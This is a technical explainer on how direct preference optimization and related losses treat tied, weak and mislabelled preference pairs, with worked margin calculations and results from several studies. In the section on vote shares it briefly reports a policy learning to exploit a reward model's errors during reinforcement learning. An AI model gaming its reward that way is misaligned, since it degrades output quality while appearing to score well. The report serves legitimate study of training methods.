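The exact loss also has its minimum in the right place if the flip rate is correct. Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as biased, along with cDPO, and its average value does differ from that of the clean loss. It also pushes less strongly than DPO when a label contradicts the model. If the margin in favour of the recorded choice is −2.2, the exact loss gives a push of 0.21, while DPO gives 0.9.

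rDPO needs more data in return. In the bounds that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for a simplified class of policies, the number of pairs required grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the flip rate. That is about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

### What a global correction does to ties

cDPO and rDPO treat tied pairs like any other pairs. When a tied pair has one label, cDPO raises its margin to 1.39, which implies an 80% probability for a preference that does not exist. rDPO is worse because its push on the margin starts at 0.83 and never falls below 0.33, so the loss has no lower limit. After 100 units of training, the margin reaches 4.6 under plain DPO and more than 30 under rDPO. These figures are for a single pair trained alone. In practice, other pairs, a short training run and limits on the model's parameters hold the margin back.

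Balanced labels cancel these pushes only on average, and rDPO amplifies any imbalance that remains. If 55 of 100 similar ties are labeled in the same direction, the best common margin is 0.20 under DPO, as before, but 0.34 under rDPO and 0.12 under cDPO.

Ties can also make a developer overestimate the flip rate. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found noise of 20% to 40% in preference data, but its definition of noise covers ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. Suppose an auditor disagrees with 20% of a file's labels, but only because 40% of the pairs are ties and the auditor picks the other response in half of them. The true flip rate is then zero. If the developer sets the flip rate in rDPO to 0.2, the best margin for a clean preference of 0.7 is 1.61, nearly twice the correct 0.85, and the margin for a clean preference of 0.9 has no upper limit. Chowdhury and colleagues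 treat the flip rate as known in their proofs and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. Cross-validation might reveal the mistake if the validation labels are good enough.

### Offsets, a squared loss and geometric averaging

Other losses use preference strength without a target probability. For the Llama 2 reward models, Meta subtracted an offset Δ from the reward difference m, which made the loss −log σ(m − Δ). On one of the two scales it tried, Δ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". DPO with an offset (ODPO), a 2024 method, applies the same idea to policies and calculates Δ from the gap between two scores.

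An offset hardens the labels of strong preferences and leaves weak ones unchanged. An offset of 3 raises the first push from 0.5 to 0.95. After 100 units of training, a pair with this offset has a margin of 7.5, against 4.6 without it. The margins of strong preferences therefore stay about three points above those of weak ones, but both keep growing. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

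Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) has a finite target margin. Chowdhury and colleagues write its loss for one label as (m − ½)², so every recorded winner has a target margin of 0.5, and training reduces larger margins toward it. Some papers leave β out of the margin and write the same target as 1/(2β). IPO is meant to keep the policy near its reference when labels are unanimous or nearly so. With unanimous labels, the DPO loss has no minimum, and with nearly unanimous labels, its best margin is very large.

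With a soft label q, IPO's target becomes q − ½, which is 0.2 for a q of 0.7, 0.4 for 0.9 and 0.5 for 1. As q goes from 0.9 to 1, this target rises by only 0.1, whereas cross-entropy's target, the log-odds, rises from 2.2 to infinity. IPO therefore limits the influence of overconfident soft labels much better than cross-entropy does.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) softens DPO in another way. Its method, GDPO, replaces the probability of the winner with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^q · π(B)^(1−q), and swaps the weights for the loser. After the algebra, all that changes is a factor in front of the margin:

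−log σ((2q − 1)m).

GDPO gives weak preferences less influence early in training, but it does not fit the margin to their strength. For a q of 0.7, the factor is 0.4. The first push is 0.2, the same as with cross-entropy, but it continues past a margin of 0.85, where cross-entropy stops, and is still 0.12 at a margin of 2.2. The factor also delays the point at which the loss flattens out, so a weak preference can eventually overtake a strong one. If each pair trains alone, the pair with a q of 0.7 catches up with a pair with a q of 1 after about 22 units, at a margin of 3. After 100 units, its margin is 6.7, compared with 4.6 for the pair with a q of 1.

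### What happens at zero preference strength

A developer who knows that a pair is tied can set q to 0.5 or the offset to zero. The losses then behave quite differently:

| Loss | One label, tie not recognised | Tie recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Margin grows without limit (plain DPO) | Margin held at zero |
| cDPO, flip rate 0.2 | Margin stops at 1.39 | No way to use the information |
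| rDPO, flip rate 0.2 | Margin grows without limit, faster than in DPO | No way to use the information |
| Meta's offset loss | Depends on the strength rating, never stops | Margin grows without limit, as with no offset |
| IPO | Margin stops at 0.5 | Margin held at zero |
| GDPO | Margin grows without limit (plain DPO) | No push at any margin |

ODPO's treatment of weak preferences depends on how it turns scores into offsets. If the offset is proportional to the score gap, a tie gets the plain DPO loss. If the offset is the logarithm of the gap, it falls without limit as the gap closes, and the push toward the preferred response disappears.

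The choice between holding a tie's margin at zero and ignoring the tie matters when training on other pairs moves that margin. Cross-entropy pulls the margin back to zero, while GDPO leaves it where it is, much as if the developer had dropped the pair. The paper on geometric averaging defends GDPO's behavior by arguing that, for equally good responses, cross-entropy causes unnecessary updates and forces the two likelihoods to be balanced. The claim about balancing is not quite right for DPO, where a zero margin only preserves the reference model's probability ratio. The updates are unnecessary only if it is acceptable for the model to develop a preference between equally good responses.

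### Early tests of softer losses

The main experiments from 2024 used models that are now old and small, but some isolate the effect of the loss well. Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 training pairs and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After they reversed 40% of the labels at random, the final mean reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99.

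They tested the same corrections on separate reward models, which they then used for reinforcement learning. Here the uncorrected method scored 0.78, the conservative version 0.87 and the robust version 0.94. Label smoothing thus helped the reward model but hurt the policy that learned directly from the pairs. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed flip rate of 0.1, Llama-2-7B's win rate over the starting model improved by 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with cDPO and 51.2% with rDPO.

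The film review results show how the methods handle flips but provide little evidence about ties, because the researchers removed every pair with a reward gap of 0.1 or less to ensure the original labels were clean.

The paper on geometric averaging tested soft labels for individual pairs. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L judged each pair in both orders, and they averaged its probabilities for each choice across the two orders. Most pairs in the original data sets had a q between 0.95 and 1, so the researchers built closer pairs by pairing each winning response with a new one from PaLM 2-L. They trained the DPO model on hard labels derived from the same probabilities, which makes the comparison fair. The table shows how often each trained model beat PaLM 2-L. The paper calls the middle method cDPO, but it is soft-label cross-entropy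 because q varies by pair.

| Training data | DPO, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, only q below 0.8 | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Soft-label cross-entropy did worst where weak preferences were most common, even though it should have helped there. It was still the best of the three at predicting the judge's preferences, on average across pairs comparing PaLM 2-L's plans with those of humans, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on the pairs with human-written plans to 61.6% on those with GPT-4's plans.

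The researchers call this an objective mismatch. At test time, each model generated text by taking the most likely token at every step. A policy with accurate margins can still have its most likely response in a low-reward region if the reference model gave that region high probability. Larger margins would have moved the policy away from it. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of β. When the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 on the plans, DPO did best at 0.1 and GDPO at 0.3. Cross-entropy has smaller target margins than either, so it may need a smaller β to move the policy as far.

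GDPO consistently beat DPO in this table, but only by two to three points. PaLM 2-L wrote half of the training responses, supplied the labels and judged the results, so a bias in that model could affect the whole comparison.

### Graded labels for reward models

The case for soft labels is stronger for reward models. Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 and 2 billion parameters on pairs that a 27-billion-parameter reward model had scored. They treated its probabilities as the truth and produced four versions of each label: the exact probability, a random win or loss drawn with that probability, a three-level label (0, 0.5 or 1) and a five-level label (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1).

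They rounded at random so that the average stayed correct. A pair with a true probability of 0.6, for example, got 0.8 a third of the time and 0.5 otherwise. All four versions therefore have the same expected loss and the same best margins. They differ only in how much random noise each label adds, and Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels tighten a standard bound on overfitting. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models on unfamiliar data, was as follows:

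| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a single middle level. On familiar data the differences were below one point. But the win-or-loss labels were random draws, so many of them were minority votes. Majority labels would be less noisy, and the experiment does not show whether graded labels would beat them.

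In a second test, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and replaced some of them with ties labelled 0.5. The Gemma model's accuracy on RewardBench was 83.2% with no ties, 84.9% with a quarter of the pairs tied and 82.8% with half tied. The Llama model's accuracy also changed little. When every pair was a tie, both models did no better than guessing. The effect on confidence was much larger. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the Gemma model's average loss against the true probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69, so the model trained without ties was far too confident.

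### Vote shares against majority labels

The 2024 experiments used soft labels simulated by a model. A 2026 study, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, includes a comparison based on votes from several human annotators. The study trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model once on vote shares and once on majority labels, then tested both versions on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

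| Data and labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Vote shares did not consistently improve accuracy, but they made the probabilities on PPE-P more realistic. Even so, only one of the four models beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%. Vote shares from a handful of annotators evidently reduce overconfidence but do not eliminate it.

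The difference was clearer when the researchers used the MultiPref reward models to train a policy. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 20,000 prompts, then used a larger reward model to score its answers to 500 other prompts. With the majority-label reward model, the answers soon got worse as the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors. This did not happen with the reward model trained on vote shares. The two reward models performed about equally well when the researchers used them only to pick the best of several finished answers. Smaller reward differences on disputed pairs may give the policy less to exploit, which matters more the harder the developer optimises.

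This result supports soft labels for weak and split preferences. It provides little evidence about ties, which the study did not test separately.

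## What changes when the model can predict a tie?

A soft label of 0.5 describes a tie as an even mixture of a win and a loss. Statisticians have long had models of paired comparisons that treat a tie as a separate outcome. If a developer records ties and replaces Bradley-Terry with one of these models, each tie becomes evidence that the margin is small. In experiments, this let language models train on ties without the drop in quality seen with plain DPO. The change is smaller than it sounds, because with a fixed tie parameter, both of the usual models treat a tie exactly like votes for both sides.

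### Two models with a draw

The older model, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, starts from a limit on perception. Suppose A's true reward exceeds its rival's by d, and a judge perceives d plus a random error. If the error follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) and the judge always picks the response that seems better, the chance of picking A is σ(d), as in Bradley-Terry. Rao and Kupper added a threshold α. The judge picks A if the perceived difference is above α, picks the rival if it is below −α, and otherwise calls a tie:

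P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(A loses) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(A loses).

Papers usually give the threshold as a tie parameter, ν = exp(α). When ν is 1, the threshold is zero and ties disappear.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from Luce's choice axiom. Applied to a pair, the axiom requires the odds of a win against a loss to equal the ratio of the two responses' strengths, exp(d), whether or not judges can also call a tie. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two chances:

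P(tie) = 2ν √(P(A wins) · P(A loses)).

If P(A loses) is x, then P(A wins) is x·exp(d) and P(tie) is 2νx·exp(d/2). These probabilities add up to 1, so x = 1/(1 + exp(d) + 2ν·exp(d/2)). When ν is 0, the probability of a tie is 0.

In their paper on ties, Chen and colleagues assume that two equally good responses tie half the time. That requires a ν of 3 in Rao-Kupper (an α of 1.10) and a ν of 1 in Davidson. The rounded probabilities are:

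| Model | True margin | A wins | Tie | A loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Rao-Kupper | 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| Davidson | 2 | 53% | 39% | 7% |

When ν is 1, Davidson's model gives the same probabilities as two independent Bradley-Terry votes, each with half the margin. A wins if it gets both votes, ties if it gets one and loses if it gets neither, with probabilities σ(d/2)², 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2) and σ(−d/2)², respectively.

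### Does dropping ties exaggerate preferences?

Suppose the true margin is 2 and a developer drops every tie. Under Davidson, the remaining wins and losses have odds of exp(2), so they still imply a margin of 2. Under Rao-Kupper, the odds are 71.1 to 4.3, which implies a margin of 2.8. A weak preference's margin of 0.41 likewise becomes 0.61. The excess grows with the true margin but never exceeds α.

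Once ties are dropped, the remaining votes give little evidence about whether Rao-Kupper or Davidson is the right model. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1. Under Rao-Kupper, the decisive votes imply a margin of 1.47 for each of these pairs and 2.80 for A against C. Davidson's model would require the A-C margin to be the sum of the other two, 2.94, which is close to 2.80. For margins up to 2, dropping ties therefore has much the same effect as multiplying every margin by 1.4 or 1.5, and a larger β would offset most of that.

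If the labelling screen has no tie button, the error can go the other way. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves a theorem about this case, assuming the Rao-Kupper model and that judges who would have called a tie toss a fair coin. The recorded share for A is then the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie. With a ν of 3 and a true margin of 2, that share is 83%, which implies a margin of only 1.6. The shrinkage is at most log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.51 when ν is 3.

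The paper's abstract attributes the bias to disregarding ties, but the theorem does not cover dropping them, which has the opposite effect in the same model. The size of the bias also depends on the model. Under Davidson with a ν of 1, coin tosses halve every margin:

| Treatment of ties, true margin 2 | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Decided by coin toss | 1.6 | 1.0 |

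Assuming that judges settle ties by coin toss is also a strong assumption. In Rao and Kupper's model, judges who call a tie do perceive a difference, but it falls below their threshold. If they follow that perceived difference when forced to choose, they pick A with probability σ(2), and the labels imply the true margin without bias.

Liu and colleagues propose a correction for files without ties. At each step, their algorithm works out which true margin would produce the model's current one, subtracts the resulting bias term, and puts the adjusted margin into the Bradley-Terry loss. Taken literally, this moves the margin the wrong way. If the true margin is 2 and ties are labeled by coin toss, the adjusted margin settles at 1.61. Because the adjustment makes margins larger, the model's own margin is about 1.28. If the algorithm instead added the bias term, evaluated at the model's own margin,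 that margin would be 2.

The method nevertheless did well in tests on Anthropic's dialogue data. With a Pythia model of 160 million parameters, accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% for plain DPO to 60.4% with ν at 5. With 2.8 billion parameters, the corrected model won 55.8% of decided comparisons against plain DPO with Llama-3-70B as the judge, and 53.7% with Qwen2-72B. The gain may have little to do with ties, because making margins larger in the loss has much the same effect as raising β, and every run used a β of 0.1.

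### Training on a tie label

Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO by using the margin m as the reward difference. They call the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of its label. For DPO-RK, this gives

- for a win: −log σ(m − α)
- for a tie: −log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α), plus a constant.

The win loss is DPO with a fixed offset, like the offset losses earlier. The table shows how strongly each label pushes the margin m up, with the usual tie parameters. For plain DPO, one response in a tied pair is arbitrarily labelled the winner, and m is its margin over the other.

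| Label and current margin | Plain DPO | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, m = 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Win, m = 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tie, m = 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie, m = 2.2 | 0.10 | −0.71 | −0.25 |

A tie has no effect when the margin is zero. If training on other pairs has moved the margin, the tie pulls it back towards zero, more strongly in DPO-RK than in the other variant. Neither variant limits the margin of a pair whose only label is a win, so both can still memorise single labels.

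In DPO-RK, the loss for a tie is the loss for a win plus the loss for a defeat, so training on one tie is the same as including the pair in both orders, each with the offset. In DPO-D, the loss for a tie is half the loss for a win plus half the loss for a defeat. When ν = 1, the DPO-D loss for a win is −2 log σ(m/2), so DPO-D is plain DPO with β halved, a soft label of 0.5 on every tie, and the whole loss doubled.

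Chen and colleagues tried a range of β, so the halved β cannot explain an advantage over plain DPO that holds across the whole range. The remaining difference is how the two methods label ties. Plain DPO treated the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner, while DPO-D in effect gave half a vote to each. The main comparison lacks the natural control, which is plain DPO with ties labelled 0.5.

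### Results in translation and summarization

On the translation and summarization data described earlier, both variants trained on clear and tied pairs. Their best scores were about as high as those of plain DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they reached those scores while staying closer to the reference model. At a given distance from the reference model, they scored higher than plain DPO.

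The variants also gave held-out ties much smaller margins. With β at 0.1, the standard deviation of the margins on held-out tied translations was 1.3 for DPO-RK and 2.0 for DPO-D, compared with 4.8 for plain DPO trained on the same pairs. Mean margins on clear pairs were 2.9 for DPO-RK and 4.6 for DPO-D, compared with 2.4 for plain DPO. Because margins shrank on ties and grew on clear pairs, the improvement is more than a change of scale.

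Chen and colleagues then used the margins to classify each held-out pair as clear or tied, according to the most likely outcome. With the usual parameters, this amounts to a cutoff. Rao-Kupper calls a pair tied if its margin is within 0.85 of zero, and Davidson if it is within 1.39. Half the pairs were ties, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results with β at 0.1:

| Rule | Training | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Overall |
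|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | DPO, clear pairs | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Rao-Kupper | DPO, clear and tied | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao-Kupper | DPO-RK, clear and tied | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| Davidson | DPO, clear pairs | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| Davidson | DPO, clear and tied | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
| Davidson | DPO-D, clear and tied | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

The fixed cutoffs put plain DPO at some disadvantage. With Davidson's rule, plain DPO trained on ties classified too many clear pairs as ties, so a lower cutoff might have improved its score. The test also left out the hard cases, ordinary weak preferences, because it used clear pairs with the largest quality gaps and tied pairs with the smallest. Even so, the best models misclassified about a quarter of the pairs, and with β set to 1, accuracy fell to 58.5% for DPO-RK and 62.7% for DPO-D.

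The later version of the paper, which Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports gains over plain DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. Their conference slides describe a further Chinese-English test in which a tie is a pair of translations that different quality metrics rank differently. Both variants did better on every metric than DPO trained on clear pairs. By the definitions used here, many of these pairs are closer to split pairs than to ties, because each metric may score one translation clearly higher. The training loss treats both kinds of pair the same way, because it counts a tie as votes for both sides.

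### When every answer is correct

The slides describe a mathematics experiment on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved 70.9% of the test problems before preference training. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each training problem and, if all eight were correct, took two at random as a tie. They report better accuracy than with plain DPO and attribute it to the model keeping more of the answers it already had right. This fits the tie loss, which penalises any shift in probability from one correct solution to the other, relative to the reference model.

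But two correct solutions can still differ in quality, and *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) suggests that the difference is useful. It trains with DPO on GSM8K questions for which correctness no longer distinguishes the sampled answers. Test accuracy rose by 7.7% when a strong judge ranked the answers by quality and by 1.5% when the model ranked them itself, but fell by 0.1% when the ranking was random. Labeling such pairs as ties would discard whatever the strong judge detected. It would also have prevented little harm in this setting, since even random ranking barely lowered accuracy.

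Another option is not to compare tied responses. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) does this with GraphDPO, which arranges several responses to a prompt in a graph, with links from better responses to worse ones and none between equals. On GSM8K, the graph has two layers, correct and incorrect. With eight samples per question and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GraphDPO reached 92.4%. PRO, which ranks all the responses in strict order and so orders equal ones arbitrarily, reached 88.8%. DPO with the same number of samples was 1.8 points below PRO.

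GraphDPO differs from PRO both in how it treats ties and in how it divides the loss among responses, so its 3.6-point gain cannot be attributed to ties alone. The comparison favours leaving tied responses unordered over ordering them arbitrarily, but it does not test either approach against a loss that predicts ties.

### TODO and the effect of the offset

Tests on general chat data give less clear results. In *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization), Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) independently derived the same loss as DPO-RK. They set α to 0.5, which gives a ν of 1.65. Two equally good responses then tie only 24% of the time, and a tie is never the most likely of the three outcomes, which would require a ν above 2.

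The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and counted pairs with equal quality scores as ties. Such pairs make up 17.0% of the full data set. The table shows the scores out of ten that GPT-4 Turbo gave the models' answers on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

| Ties in training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
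|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

On Mistral, TODO's gain over DPO was largest when the training data had no ties. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a constant offset, so the ability to predict ties cannot explain that gain. The offset raises the gradient weight on each pair at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.62, and training DPO somewhat longer or at a higher learning rate might have had the same effect. Every training set had 20,000 pairs, so sets with more ties had fewer clear preferences, which may be why both methods got worse on Mistral as the share of ties rose.

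Results on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC and MMLU, are hard to interpret. With plain DPO, Mistral averaged 66.2% when the training data had no ties, 70.6% with 10% ties, 70.8% with 20% and 65.6% with 30%. These jumps suggest that scores vary more between training runs than between methods. On Llama 3, DPO and TODO never differed by more than 0.6 points, and TODO's best average, 71.1%, was the same as the model's average before preference training.

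Guo and colleagues also tried votes from Chatbot Arena, a public arena where people had marked 29.4% of pairs as ties. They measured how often a trained Mistral model preferred the right response in held-out pairs without ties:

| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |
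| TODO, α = 0.2 | 77.7% | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.3% | 76.9% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| TODO, α = 0.8 | Diverged | 75.5% | 77.3% | 76.4% |

The paper compares its method with others using the results for an α of 0.1, although the main text gives the setting as 0.5. Adding arena ties raised accuracy by 1.7 points with an α of 0.1, but by only 0.3 with an α of 0.5. A single accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point on a test set of 1,500 pairs, the size Guo and colleagues describe for UltraFeedback. Adding UltraFeedback ties lowered accuracy at every setting that allows a comparison. HelpSteer2-Preference found that equal scores are a poor sign that two responses are equally good, whereas arena voters choose the tie button directly.

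Larger thresholds made training unstable. Three of the four runs with an α of 1.2 diverged, yet DPO-RK trained successfully with 1.10. Different values of β may explain this. Guo and colleagues used 0.01, so a margin of 1 requires the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities to move by 100. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 or more, so a shift of 10 or less is enough.

For a tied pair, the gradient raises one response's log-probability exactly as strongly as it lowers the other's, so it never directly reinforces both. This does not support Guo and colleagues' suggestion that a tie lets the model learn the content and format of both responses.

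### A test with nothing but ties

Liu and colleagues tested the same loss, which they call TDPO, on Anthropic's dialogue data with ν set to 5. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and TDPO on sets with different shares of ties. Llama-3-70B labelled the ties and Qwen2-72B judged the answers, and then the two models swapped roles. TDPO won more often as the share of ties rose, and it did best when every pair was tied.

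That last result provides little evidence about what TDPO can learn. Every margin is zero when training starts, and a tie produces no gradient at zero margin. If every pair is a tie, no margin ever moves, so TDPO should return the starting model unchanged. The comparison therefore shows that the starting model gave better answers than one trained with DPO on the recorded winners of close pairs. This is good evidence against giving ties an arbitrary winner, but dropping the ties would have avoided the harm just as well.

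### One tie parameter for every judge

A tie can reflect the annotator's caution, which the tie parameter is meant to describe, or the closeness of the two responses, which the margin is meant to describe. For example, two annotators might both follow the Rao-Kupper model, with a cautious one (ν = 9) calling a tie on 80% of equal pairs and a decisive one (ν = 1.22) on 10%. When one response leads by a true margin of 2, the cautious annotator still calls a tie 53% of the time and the decisive one 4%, so a tie from the decisive annotator is better evidence that the responses are equal. If the model fits a separate ν for each annotator, the decisive annotator's tie pulls a predicted margin of 2 toward zero with a gradient of 0.76, and the cautious annotator's tie with 0.44. If they share a ν of 3, the gradient is 0.67 for both.

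Real judges disagree about ties, as the two annotators in *Distill, Debate, Discover* often did. Liu and colleagues asked two language models whether the responses in each of more than 160,000 pairs were equally good. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553, but the experiment used a ν of 5 for both.

A ν of 5 fits neither labeller. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 83.6% of the pairs in this data set have margins between −0.6 and 2.94. With that ν, Rao-Kupper predicts 67% ties at a margin of zero and about 20% at 2.94, so at least a sixth of all the pairs should be tied. Llama labelled only about 0.5% of them as ties and Qwen about 2%. The researchers chose 5 because it gave the best accuracy in their test of the bias correction, not because it matched the observed rate of ties.

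The overall share of ties does not determine ν either. With a ν of 3, a dataset in which every pair has a margin of 2 contains 25% ties, and so does one in which half the pairs are exactly equal and the other half have an obvious winner. Chen and colleagues set the share at one half in their translation data by selecting one tied pair for every clear one.

A developer who knows who cast each vote could fit a separate ν for each annotator, much as Crowd-BT fits a reliability for each one, provided the annotators judge overlapping or similar pairs. Letting ν vary between pairs would be more ambitious, but it could separate two cases that a fixed ν cannot distinguish. Both have a margin of zero, but ν would be high for the egg answer and its rewording, which most judges would call a tie, and low for the short and long answers, where nearly every judge picks a side.

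## How do methods that correct flipped labels treat a tie?

Methods that correct flipped labels mostly treat a tie as a correctly labelled pair. They assume that most labels are right and look for pairs where the model scores the rejected response higher. If the model scores the two tied responses equally, these methods don't flag the arbitrary label, and training pushes the margin between the scores in the label's direction. If the model already scores one response higher and the label prefers the other, they treat the label as a probable flip.

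### Estimating the chance that a label is right

The basic version has two states, a label that is right and a label that is reversed. Let m be the margin in favour of the recorded choice and f the assumed flip rate. Before looking at the pair, a developer would give its label a chance of 1 − f of being right. The model's own preference, σ(m), then serves as evidence, and Bayes' rule combines the two into a confidence w:

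w = (1 − f)σ(m) / [(1 − f)σ(m) + fσ(−m)].

Holding w fixed, the developer takes one training step on a mixture of the DPO loss for the recorded pair and the DPO loss for the reversed pair,

−w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m),

and then recalculates w from the new margin.

The mixture resembles a soft label whose target changes with the current margin m. The log-odds of w are m + log((1 − f)/f), so at a flip rate f of 0.1 the target margin is always 2.2 above the current one. Conservative DPO with the same flip rate has a fixed target of 2.2, and the margin stops there.

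The push on the margin is w − σ(m), the same as under the exact loss for a known flip rate. When f is below one half, the target lies above the current margin, so the push is always in the recorded direction. At a margin of −4.4, w is 0.10 and the push is 0.09, compared with 0.99 in plain DPO. The reversed loss nearly removes the suspicious pair's push but does not reverse its direction. Any real correction has to come from similar pairs with correct labels, which the suspicious pair now barely opposes.

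### A tie at a margin of zero

Suppose a single label marks A as better than its own rewording. At the start m is 0 and σ(m) is 0.5, so the model provides no evidence either way and w is 1 − f, or 0.9. The push is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is 80% of DPO's 0.5. As the margin grows, so does the confidence. The table measures training on this one pair in the same units as before.

| Training on this pair alone | Margin, plain DPO | Margin, two-state method | Confidence in the label |
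|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 10 units | 2.2 | 2.0 | 98.5% |
| 100 units | 4.6 | 4.4 | 99.9% |

The extra confidence comes from the label itself. Training on the label raised the margin, and the formula for w then uses that margin as evidence that the label was right. Similar pairs can provide independent evidence of a real preference, but not in a tie, because neither response is preferred.

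The two-state method also weakens the protection that balanced labels give. Suppose two similar ties have opposite labels, and training on other pairs has moved their common margin to 2.2. In plain DPO, the two ties pull the margin back toward zero with an average strength of 0.40. The two-state method assigns only 50% confidence to the label that contradicts the model, which reduces the average pull to 0.16. At a margin of 4.4, the pull is 0.49 in DPO and 0.04 in the two-state method.

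### RE-PO and the reliability of annotators

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this two-state formula but replaces 1 − f with a separate reliability η for each annotator, as in Crowd-BT. Each η starts at 0.9 and, after each batch, moves a tenth of the way towards the average confidence in that annotator's labels.

Cao and colleagues write that a very low w flips the direction of training toward the true preference. With the DPO loss, this happens only if η is below one half, for the reason given above.

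RE-PO also works with other losses. It subtracts the loss for the recorded pair from the loss for the reversed pair and uses σ to turn the difference into a probability. For DPO, this again gives σ(m). For IPO, it changes the objective, and the researchers acknowledge that this happens with losses that are not likelihoods. Without RE-PO, IPO stops the margin of a tie with one label at 0.5. With RE-PO, the difference between the two squared losses is proportional to the margin, so the push on the margin never reaches zero and there is no stopping point.

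As in Crowd-BT, a tie at a margin of zero contains no information about the annotator. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability η converges to the true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated, but they have to exclude the case where p is one half for every pair. A real model often has large margins on ties, and about half the labels on those ties then contradict the model. If 40% of an annotator's pairs are ties of this kind and the annotator makes no mistakes on the rest, the estimated reliability falls to about 0.8.

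In the main experiments, RE-PO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for both models with all four losses. The data did not name the annotators, so all pairs shared one reliability. With the DPO loss, the length-corrected win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. The Mistral gain depends heavily on the starting reliability. Values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%, and the researchers appear to have chosen 0.9 using the same benchmark.

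A second test used MultiPref, whose training set has labels from 227 identified annotators. The length-corrected win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral, and the gains were similar with a different judge model. Reliability ended near 1 for most annotators and much lower for a minority. MultiPref's annotators often disagree sincerely, so some of that minority may have unusual tastes and make few errors.

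RE-PO finds some labels that look plainly wrong. In one pair, both responses correctly put a text in the category "film", but the chosen response then invented and answered several more problems. RE-PO gave this pair's label a 3.7% chance of being right. The experiments did not measure what happened to ties.

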